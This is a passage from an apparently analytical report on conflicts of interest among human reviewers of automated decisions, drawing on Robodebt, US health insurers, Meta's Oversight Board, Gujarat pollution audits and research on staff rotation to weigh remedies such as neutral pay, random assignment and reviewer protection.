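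The finding that professionals put company interests before fairness comes from the follow-up interviews and workshops, not from the 1,411 people's choices. Thirteen volunteers gave interviews, and seven people attended the workshops for professionals. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the fuller report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), quotes one interviewee who asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination.

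The interviews suggest that a conflict of interest can exist without a bonus or a threat. These professionals regarded loyalty to their employer as part of the job, and may well have answered "no" if a form had asked them to declare a conflict. Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, and the researchers chose not to count the answers.

Another result casts doubt on such forms. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals how much they had relied on the AI, and found no significant relation between their answers and how often they had followed it. People may be able to describe their bonus scheme more accurately than their own habits, so a deployer will learn more from pay rules, budgets, contracts and managers' instructions than from asking reviewers whether they feel impartial.

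### Robodebt: from a budget target to a league table

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government's savings target can become a conflict for individual staff. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019, including a manual programme that preceded the online system of 2016. Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking employers for details. Robodebt instead treated tax records as enough to raise a debt.

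The central error was averaging income across fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits while earning nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, despite having reported everything correctly. An officer who asked for payslips could have found the mistake.

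Karen Harfield, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, learned around September 2016 that the department was averaging more people's income than it had intended. According to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022), she told a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, that senior staff resisted an overhaul because government budget targets required more interventions. This is the second conflict in the table. The savings forecast assumed a certain number of cases, so fixing the method would have left a gap in the budget.

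A former compliance officer, who testified under the pseudonym Craig Simpson, described what this looked like for frontline staff. According to the news report *Robodebt royal commission*, he described a spreadsheet that ranked officers by the calls they made and the debts they raised. Managers told officers whether they were meeting their targets but not what the targets were. He and some colleagues noticed early on that the calculations rested on invalid assumptions. He said managers replied that questioning policy was not the officers' role, and in essence told them to "shut up". The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 41* (2023), the official record of that hearing, lists his signed statement among the exhibits.

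Simpson worked there only from May to December 2015, so his evidence covers the manual stage. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* describes similar pressure later. Former contractors say that team leaders wanted at least 15 debts a week, and that officers who missed their targets effectively lost their jobs. The department denied setting weekly debt targets. Both accounts could be true if team leaders set the numbers themselves. Ranking officers by debts raised would also give them a reason to approve doubtful debts, even without a quota.

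Fear affected managers too. At the same hearing, Tenille Collins, a former director at the department, said that in December 2016 she had switched off automatic debts for people who had not answered the department's letters. By her account, her superior screamed at her for about an hour, and had threatened her job on other occasions. The superior died in 2021 and could not respond to the allegations. Collins believed the department resumed averaging some months later.

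Even a review officer with no conflict of interest, no targets and no fear would have struggled to check a debt raised under robodebt. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports the evidence of Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, who said that the files no longer explained how a debt had arisen and that staff had no training in reviewing decisions based on averaging.

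The Robodebt scheme took more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation to settle a class action. The New Daily (2024) quotes a later verdict that the public servants responsible "lost their objectivity" as they pursued an operational objective. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Two call for consulting frontline staff and listening to their feedback, and another calls for a body that can audit automated decisions. None restricts debt targets for staff, so an agency could follow all 57 and still rank its officers by the debts they raise.

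### Polish job centres: when managers fear overrides

In the Polish job centres described earlier, advisers could change the category an algorithm gave a jobseeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, reported in 2019 that advisers had changed fewer than 1% of the algorithm's results. It attributed this to too little time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the algorithm was objective.

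Of these explanations, only the fear of supervisors is a conflict of interest. The override rate alone cannot show which explanation applies, but comparing offices might. If two job centres have similar clients and workloads and use the same algorithm, but one almost never overrides it, the deployer should ask what that centre's manager has told the staff.

The managers in this case had a personal reason to prefer the algorithm's answer, even though it could not earn them money. They feared scrutiny from above, and an override left a trace that an inspector could question, while an adviser who accepted a wrong category left no such trace.

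Poland ended the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules for it belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The Tribunal did not decide whether advisers had been free to disagree with the algorithm.

### American health insurers

An insurer that pays for treatment out of its own funds saves money on each refusal unless it is overturned on appeal. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches.

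Cigna replied that the software only matched codes and used no AI, that the review took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. Patients could still be billed, however. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence of perfunctory review. It is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest, because the doctors might have trusted the software regardless of who saved money. In many plans that Cigna administers, the patient's employer pays the claims, so the immediate saving goes to the employer. To establish a conflict, an investigator would need to see how Cigna paid and ranked the doctors.

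The insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal.

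This target rewards staff for agreeing with the system, whether or not that means refusing care. In principle, it would also stop them from ending a stay earlier than predicted. But if the prediction is too short, an employee can correct it only by missing the target, and the insurer saves the cost of the extra days if the employee doesn't. UnitedHealth responded that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria. This response addresses who formally decides, but not the reported targets.

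Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, but dismissed others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge did not decide whether the company had let the tool replace its doctors' judgement.

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has built a similar stake into a contract. Under WISeR, a six-state pilot that it announced in 2025 to start in January 2026, technology companies use AI and human clinicians to check whether certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some nerve-stimulation implants, qualify for payment. Each company's pay depends partly on how much spending its reviews prevent. Medicare has told critics that a licensed clinician must make every refusal and that it adjusts the companies'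 pay for the quality of their work.

The clinician requirement puts a person in charge of the refusal but leaves the vendor's financial stake in place. A flat salary may protect a clinician well from that stake, but a contract that depends on the savings does not, so the terms on which each vendor employs its clinicians matter more than their licences. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed private insurers to appoint the officers who heard disputes over Medicare claims. One reason was that the insurers, unlike a WISeR vendor, had no money of their own at stake, since federal funds paid both the claims and the officers' salaries.

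## Removing conflicts through pay, reporting lines and case assignment

A deployer that finds a conflict of interest can remove it, weaken it or only disclose it. The main remedies, from strongest to weakest, are to move the review outside the unit that stands to gain, pay reviewers the same whatever they decide, assign cases at random, protect reviewers who override the AI, and have conflicted reviewers disclose their stake and step aside (recusal). Remedies rank higher the less they depend on the reviewer's honesty and courage. This ranking is a judgement, because no experiment seems to have compared all five.

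### Moving the review outside the unit that gains

A manager who must deliver savings should not supervise the people who review refusals. In *Human review*, the ICO, the British regulator, expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with job descriptions that state whom they report to. In the benefits office, reviewers could report to the head of appeals, whose budget doesn't depend on the number of refusals. Putting this reporting line in writing makes it harder for the head of the benefits unit to take over their appraisals informally.

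US rules on employers' benefit plans apply the same idea to appeals. When a patient appeals a health plan's refusal of a claim, the person who hears the appeal must not be the person who refused the claim or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the first decision. The rule still allows a close colleague of the first reviewer to hear the appeal, and both may work for an insurer that saves money on every refusal.

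In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh when they review a refusal. The Court added that the conflict matters less if the insurer keeps its claims staff separate from its finance staff and penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. A separate reporting line within the company may therefore be enough when only one department gains from a decision, but an outside reviewer is safer when the whole company gains.

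Outside reviewers cost more, take longer and usually know less about the system. If sending the warehouse worker's file to another agency adds three weeks, she may miss a rent payment while she waits. An office with thousands of refusals could keep routine files in-house and send out only those in which the worker and the employer disagree.

### Meta's Oversight Board

An outside reviewer is often paid by the organisation under review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried to make such an arrangement independent. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, many of which are made by automated systems. In one early case, an automated system had removed a Brazilian user's breast cancer awareness post because the pictures showed nipples. Meta restored the post and argued that there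 was nothing left to decide. The Board heard the case anyway, ruled against Meta and criticised its lack of proper human oversight.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back, and the trustees may not remove a member because of a ruling, so a member deciding about a single post has little financial reason to side with Meta. The Board chooses its own cases, and Meta must follow its ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. In 2021 the Board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 rulings. This is good evidence that members are willing to disagree with Meta, but weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong, because the Board picks difficult cases.

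The Board still depends on Meta in other ways. The trust's money will eventually run out, so members who want the Board to survive need Meta to keep funding it. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other early members. Meta also holds the information the Board needs. In October 2021 the Board reported that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal.

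The Board's policy recommendations are advisory. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

A company can therefore pay for fairly independent rulings on individual decisions if it gives up control of the money it has already paid, the choice of cases and the removal of members. Meta's Oversight Board has much less independence over the company's general rules, where disagreement could harm the company more. A deployer that copies the model should fund its board several years ahead and give the board direct access to the records. Even then, the model suits only second-degree review, because such a board can decide few cases. By the end of 2021, users had filed more than a million appeals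 and the Oversight Board had issued 20 rulings.

### Pay that does not depend on the outcome

Most reviewers will remain employees of the deployer, but it can at least pay them the same whatever they decide. The US benefit-plan rules require this for health and disability claims. A plan may not hire, promote, pay or dismiss a claims adjudicator or medical expert based on how likely that person is to support refusals. This plainly bans a bonus for each refusal. A bonus for closed files is less clearly banned, since its terms don't depend on the outcome.

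To stop such a bonus from favouring acceptances, the office in the earlier example could count each override as five files, since an override took 25 minutes and an acceptance took five. An adjudicator who accepts everything would then score 84 a day, and one who overrides six of 60 files would also score 84 (54 plus 30). The office would have to keep the weights accurate. If a new form cut the time for an override to 15 minutes, the same bonus would reward needless overrides.

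A flat salary avoids this problem but gives reviewers no financial reason to get through the queue or read the files carefully. The best evidence on combining neutral pay with an incentive for accuracy comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were that a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could withdraw the certification of auditors who filed false reports.

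*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not keep the reports honest. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were probably skipping measurements and writing down acceptable numbers.

The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements (back-checks). In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched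 the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The table shows how many readings of suspended particulates, an air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

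| System | Auditors' readings in this range | Back-check readings in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The gap in the second row suggests that some auditors kept making up numbers. But firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as legal at the reformed plants than at the others, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

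The reformed plants also polluted less than the rest, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

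*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutant emissions. But the original paper found no statistically significant fall in air pollution.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. An auditor whose work was not back-checked could collect the flat fee and measure nothing. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them business. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

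Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This evidence is weaker than that for the whole package because the researchers did not assign accuracy pay at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

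Governments have tended to copy only parts of the package. According to J-PAL, software in Gujarat has assigned auditors at random since 2015, so neither the regulator nor the auditors have any say in the choice. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment and bar auditors with personal, financial or professional links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules don't mention conflicts from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to future guidelines. The experiment cannot show whether random assignment would work if plants kept paying their auditors directly.

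### How far Gujarat carries over to AI review

The auditors in Gujarat resemble captured reviewers. Many of them presumably knew their numbers were false, and better incentives led them to report more honestly. A reviewer who accepts a wrong refusal because of automation bias does not know it is wrong, so neutral pay would not help. The prospect of a back-check might still make the reviewer read more carefully.

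Pollution is also easier to check than most AI decisions, because an engineer can return to the same outlet and repeat the reading. Someone checking a refused benefit claim has to phone the claimant and the employer again, and two competent people may still disagree about whether the claimant's shifts were unsafe enough to justify quitting. If the checker also sees the system's recommendation, accuracy pay may reward reviewers just for agreeing with it.

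Accuracy pay needs a lot of data too. In the earlier example, the first reviewers let through 940 refusals a month, of which 40 were wrong. Checking a random 20% means redoing 188 files, which would contain about eight of the errors. If ten people share the work, the check would find less than one error per person, so a monthly bonus would depend mostly on luck. The office would have to pool results over a year or more, or add test cases with known answers. Differences between auditors were much easier to detect in Gujarat because every reading gave a number to compare.

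Another difference is that the auditors worked for separate firms, so a central fund could take over paying them from the plants. A bank's loan reviewers are on its payroll, and even if their pay comes from another department's budget, it still comes from the bank. A regulator or an industry body could run a common fund for outside reviewers, with each deployer paying a fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They also warn that over a longer period, the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

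Accurate reviews may also lead an AI deployer to repair its system, if the error counts reach a regulator that imposes penalties. In Gujarat only the plants at serious risk of punishment seem to have cut their pollution, so accurate reviews would probably change little where nobody acts on them.

### Assigning cases at random

A manager can influence results without instructing anyone, by choosing which reviewer gets each case. Suppose an office has 300 disputed refusals and two reviewers, one who overrides 12% of them and one who overrides 2%. If the manager gives all 300 to the second reviewer, there will be about six overrides. If software splits them evenly at random, there will be about 21.

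A 2011 reform in Italy changed how auditors were assigned, without the rest of the Gujarat package. It stopped mayors from appointing their own municipalities' auditors and replaced this with random assignment. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares municipalities that had switched with those that had not, since the reform reached them at different times. The reform cut the connections between auditors and mayors, and municipal finances improved, largely because towns raised more tax. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture. These results concern budgets, so they are only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate.

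The effect was also larger where auditors had more expertise, which Vannutelli takes as a sign that reducing bias may mean giving up some knowledge. A deployer can limit this loss by drawing at random only from reviewers qualified for the case type. It should also log every reassignment, because a manager who can't choose the first reviewer may still be able to move the case later.

Random assignment does not remove a stake that all reviewers share. Under the US federal process for outside appeals, a health plan must contract with at least three independent review organisations and assign cases among them by rotation or another unbiased method, such as a random draw. The organisations may not receive financial incentives based on how likely they are to support a refusal. But the plan still chooses which organisations to hire, so each has some reason to keep the plan satisfied in order to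 have its contract renewed.

### Protecting reviewers who override

A reviewer with neutral pay and randomly assigned cases can still fear being punished by a manager for overriding a decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers app-based work such as food delivery and ride-hailing, requires platforms to have enough people to oversee automated decisions about workers and to give them the authority to override those decisions. It protects these people against dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job. A platform could therefore not lawfully discipline an employee for reversing an account suspension that the employee judged to be wrong.

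This protection is not yet in force in most of the EU. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

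On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until a late country acts, an overseer there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, because EU directives bind private companies only through national law.

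Banks and benefit offices are outside the directive, so they have to write such protection into their own rules. A useful rule would bar any penalty for a single override made in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. Someone other than the system's sponsor should appraise the reviewer.

The ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, which makes overriding the AI more work than accepting its decision unless acceptances need reasons too. An adjudicator who spent 30 seconds noting the reason for each acceptance could make 76 acceptances in a seven-hour day instead of 84. That reduction seems reasonable in return for treating acceptances and overrides more equally.

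Protecting reviewers can also shield a careless or prejudiced one. The ICO expects organisations to have a way of re-reviewing and overturning decisions, for example if there is one rogue reviewer. The safest ground for discipline is a pattern of errors in a random sample that includes both overrides and acceptances, because reviewers who never override will always look best if managers check only overrides.

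Rules that protect reviewers from reprisals do not remove a financial stake. An adjudicator who earns a bonus for refusals risks no reprisal by agreeing when the system recommends refusal, so the protection does not change that incentive. Reprisals can also be hard to prove, particularly when a manager gives a reviewer worse shifts or does not renew a temporary contract.

### Disclosing the conflict

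Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and by far the most common. It lets an organisation keep its pay scheme and reporting lines. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call its ubiquity the "one striking constant" across otherwise very different conflict-of-interest policies.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could examine the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when the conflict was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. The estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

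*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) further tests the researchers' two explanations. One is that advisers who expect others to discount their advice exaggerate more to compensate. The other is moral licensing, where advisers feel freer to mislead people they have warned.

Later experiments gave mixed results on how often disclosure backfires. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but gave advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Other researchers have found that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works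 best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in fields such as medicine.

Unlike these advisers, whose clients can ignore biased advice, reviewers make decisions that take effect. The warehouse worker cannot ignore a refusal or choose another reviewer. Telling her that the adjudicator earns a bonus for refusals might help her to appeal, but it would not make the decision fairer. It might even make the adjudicator harsher if moral licensing works the same way for reviewers, which the experiments did not test. The disclosure should therefore go to someone who can reassign the case before the decision.

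### Recusal and Canada's rules for peer reviewers

Recusal works best when a conflict concerns one case, such as a claim from a reviewer's cousin or an appeal against the reviewer's own decision, because the office can assign a colleague with little more than a delay. Recusal works badly for a conflict that the whole office shares. If every reviewer earns the same bonus for refusing claims, all of them would have to step aside from every case. Reviewers can also use recusal to avoid difficult files, so someone should record how often each reviewer steps aside and why.

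Canada has detailed rules of this kind for experts who review automated systems used by federal departments. These experts assess a whole system before launch and do not decide individual cases. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives examples of what may count as a conflict of interest: involvement in designing or implementing the system, a professional or personal relationship, and payment for the review. Reviewers must disclose such conflicts, and the department must assess and mitigate them before signing an agreement, which it should not sign if it can't mitigate them. If a conflict that can't be mitigated emerges after signing, the reviewer should step aside and the department should end the agreement.

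The guide also recommends choosing experts from outside the department and, where possible, paying the reviewer's institution instead of the individual. It warns against reciprocal reviews, in which two departments review each other's systems, because each has a reason to be lenient. At least two experts must write independent reports on systems with the highest impact level.

These rules cover the reviewer's ties more thoroughly than they cover the department's power over the reviewer. The department that wants to launch the system usually selects the expert and pays any fee, much as the plants in Gujarat once did with their auditors. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, which may discourage an expert from approving an obviously bad system. But an expert who hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. The guide allows departments to use an advisory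 board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency responsible for the rules. If the secretariat also drew individual experts at random from a qualified pool and paid them, departments could no longer reward leniency with another contract.

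## Rotating reviewers, pairs and tasks

A reviewer who starts without a conflict of interest can acquire one. An adjudicator who talks to the same employer's representative every week may come to like her, feel indebted to her for quick answers, and start giving her the benefit of the doubt. The adjudicator may also stop reading closely because the system has been right for so long. Deployers use rotation against both problems, but on different timetables. Ties between people form over months or years, so reviewers have to change posts every few years. Attention can fade within one sitting, so they also have to change tasks within the day.

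### How repeated dealings let people return favours

Courts won't enforce a corrupt bargain, so an official can keep a company's gift and still decide the case honestly. But if the two will deal with each other again, the official has a reason to return the favour, because the next gift depends on it. Rotation removes that reason and makes the company less sure how a new official will respond, so the company may not offer a gift at all.

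Abbink (1999) warns in *Staff Rotation* that this reasoning may be wrong. Bribes have swayed the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and the committee members deal with each other only over that one decision. In many experiments, people also return favours to strangers they do not expect to meet again. Field data can't easily settle the question, because bribery is hard to measure and governments tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful.

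Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, after the German federal government had ordered regular rotation in posts at risk of corruption. He recruited 54 people, most of them students, who played 30 rounds as either a firm or an official. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could offer an official between one and nine talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of two talers. If the official accepted, they received triple the amount, but there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out. The official then chose between two options. The honest one paid each player 36 talers. The other paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other people in the session three talers.

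Suppose a firm offers six talers and the official accepts. The official finishes the round with 54 talers after an honest decision and 48 after returning the favour, so honesty pays better if the two never meet again. But another six-taler bribe would be worth 18 talers to the official, so if the same firm comes back in the next round, it makes sense to give up six talers now to encourage further bribes.

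| | Same partner every round | New random partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official chose the harmful option | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Harmful decisions fell by two thirds, partly because firms offered less. Officials who were offered a bribe were no more likely to reject it than before, but more of them took the money and still decided honestly.

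Abbink took the figures for fixed partners from an earlier experiment with 18 pairs, so he did not assign people at random to the two conditions. His players also sat behind curtains and never knew whom they faced, whereas real officials usually know. The experiment left out the cost of training people for new posts, which he says governments must weigh against the reduction in corruption. The final article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004.

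Later experiments found that rotation reduced corruption among officials, but they differ on how it affected firms. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. The German players who acted as firms seem to have expected this, since they bribed less often and offered less. In Špalek's *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), where officials had committed themselves to returning favours, rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

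These results matter to a deployer only if the reviewer deals repeatedly with someone who can return a favour, such as an employer's representative who contests many claims, or a vendor's account manager who offers training and perhaps a future job. If a reviewer takes anonymous files from a queue and speaks to no one, moving them every two years would sacrifice knowledge of the work without breaking any such relationship.

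### Audit partners and the cost of lost knowledge

Company audits offer much more evidence from real workplaces. An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002, partners in the United States must leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. Regulators hoped that rotation would keep partners from growing too close to a client's managers and that each successor would take a "fresh look". But the successor also knows less about the client.

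In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential data from the American audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of which were due to the five-year limit. They looked for signs of poor audits, such as accounts that later needed correcting and faults that inspectors found. On average, quality did not fall as a partner's term went on, and a new partner brought little improvement. However, companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change.

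Audit hours rose in a new partner's first year and then fell steadily, while fees dropped that year and then rose. At large clients, the extra partner hours came in the year before the change, which suggests that the successor was already shadowing the outgoing partner. The firms seem to have avoided a drop in quality by paying for a careful handover.

Rotation may still be useful. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline, and their data cannot show what would happen without a limit. Australia introduced a five-year limit in 2004. Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, cite research on the period before the limit that found worse audits when a partner had stayed for more than seven years, specifically at firms outside the largest six. Their own study covers 25,756 company-years under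 the limit, from 2004 to 2023, and found no change in the quality of companies' accounts after a new partner took over within the same audit firm.

Other studies found different results, in both directions. A study of 171 American rotations found some evidence of more misstatements in the first year or years after a change, according to CFO Dive. Lennox, Wu and Zhang found an improvement in China, in a study of 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010 described in CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* They could see whether an auditor had made a company correct its draft profits before publishing them, a more direct measure than most. These corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first.

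The increase in the outgoing partner's last year cannot come from a fresh perspective, because that partner was still in charge. The researchers attribute it to departing partners cleaning up the accounts so that their successors don't find the problems. A deployer could get some of this benefit without rotating reviewers by telling them that a colleague will later reread some of their files.

New reviewers can take a long time to learn the work. Biswas and colleagues cite interviews in which American partners said they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. If so, a partner with a five-year limit may have only two years left to use that understanding. A benefit reviewer probably learns faster, since the law stays the same from one employer to the next. But a reviewer who moves to a different AI system has to learn where it tends to go wrong, and should stay long enough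 to use that knowledge.

Audit firms often ease the change by choosing a successor who knows the old partner. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* describes a study of 4,257 pairs of outgoing and incoming auditors in China. Auditors who had worked with the outgoing auditor were more likely to get the job. The researchers feared that such successors would be reluctant to criticise a friend's work, but found no loss of quality. Successors with these ties were more likely to attach a warning to a client's accounts. The firms chose the successors and may have picked the best people, so this is only moderate evidence that appointing a former colleague is safe.

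### Rotating outside reviewers

Johann Laux applies the same idea to the outside auditors of AI systems by proposing periodical mandates. He sees a particular risk of leniency because the AI Act lets developers choose the body that certifies them and because a few powerful companies may provide much of the work. But short terms could make auditors less competent, so he suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard.

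Evidence from company audits suggests that his worry about competence is justified but that money can reduce the problem. Large audit firms had a second partner available to shadow the first, but a small body that certifies AI systems may have only one person who understands a given kind of model. Very short terms could also cause problems. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven, so over nine years at least one partner must serve a shorter term. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) starts from the prediction that this partner will put less effort into getting to know the client.

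American health insurance rotates cases among reviewers instead of limiting how long each reviewer serves. As the previous section described, a health plan under the federal process must spread outside appeals among at least three independent review organisations. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires the organisation to consider each claim afresh, without being bound by the plan's earlier decision. But its provisions on referring cases set no limit on how long an organisation may work for the same plan. With three organisations, each can expect to keep reviewing about a third of the plan's appeals for as long as its contract lasts.

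The federal rule allows either rotation or a random draw. The draw is safer because when the organisations take turns in a fixed order, the plan knows which one comes next. A plan with two appeals waiting could send the weaker refusal to the more lenient organisation by choosing which appeal to forward first.

State processes give the plan less control. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the state or an independent body must assign the organisation, never the insurer, the plan or the patient. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 284-43A-150* requires insurers to follow the order in a registry run by the state's insurance commissioner, unless an organisation has a conflict of interest. A deployer that uses outside reviewers could ask a regulator or an industry body to keep such a registry.

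### Keeping attention when errors are rare

Reviewers without conflicts of interest can still miss errors because errors are rare. Watching for something that seldom appears is tiring, and people may detect less as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People who rarely see an error also come to expect none, so they demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

Reviewers who come to expect fewer errors can miss many more of them, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose a reviewer scores each recommendation by how wrong it looks. Correct recommendations score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who questions everything above 1 catches 84% of the wrong recommendations and needlessly questions 16% of the correct ones. If, after months without an error, the reviewer questions only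 scores above 2, they catch 50% of the wrong recommendations and question about 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer can still tell right from wrong as well as before and need not be tired, so a break alone may not help.

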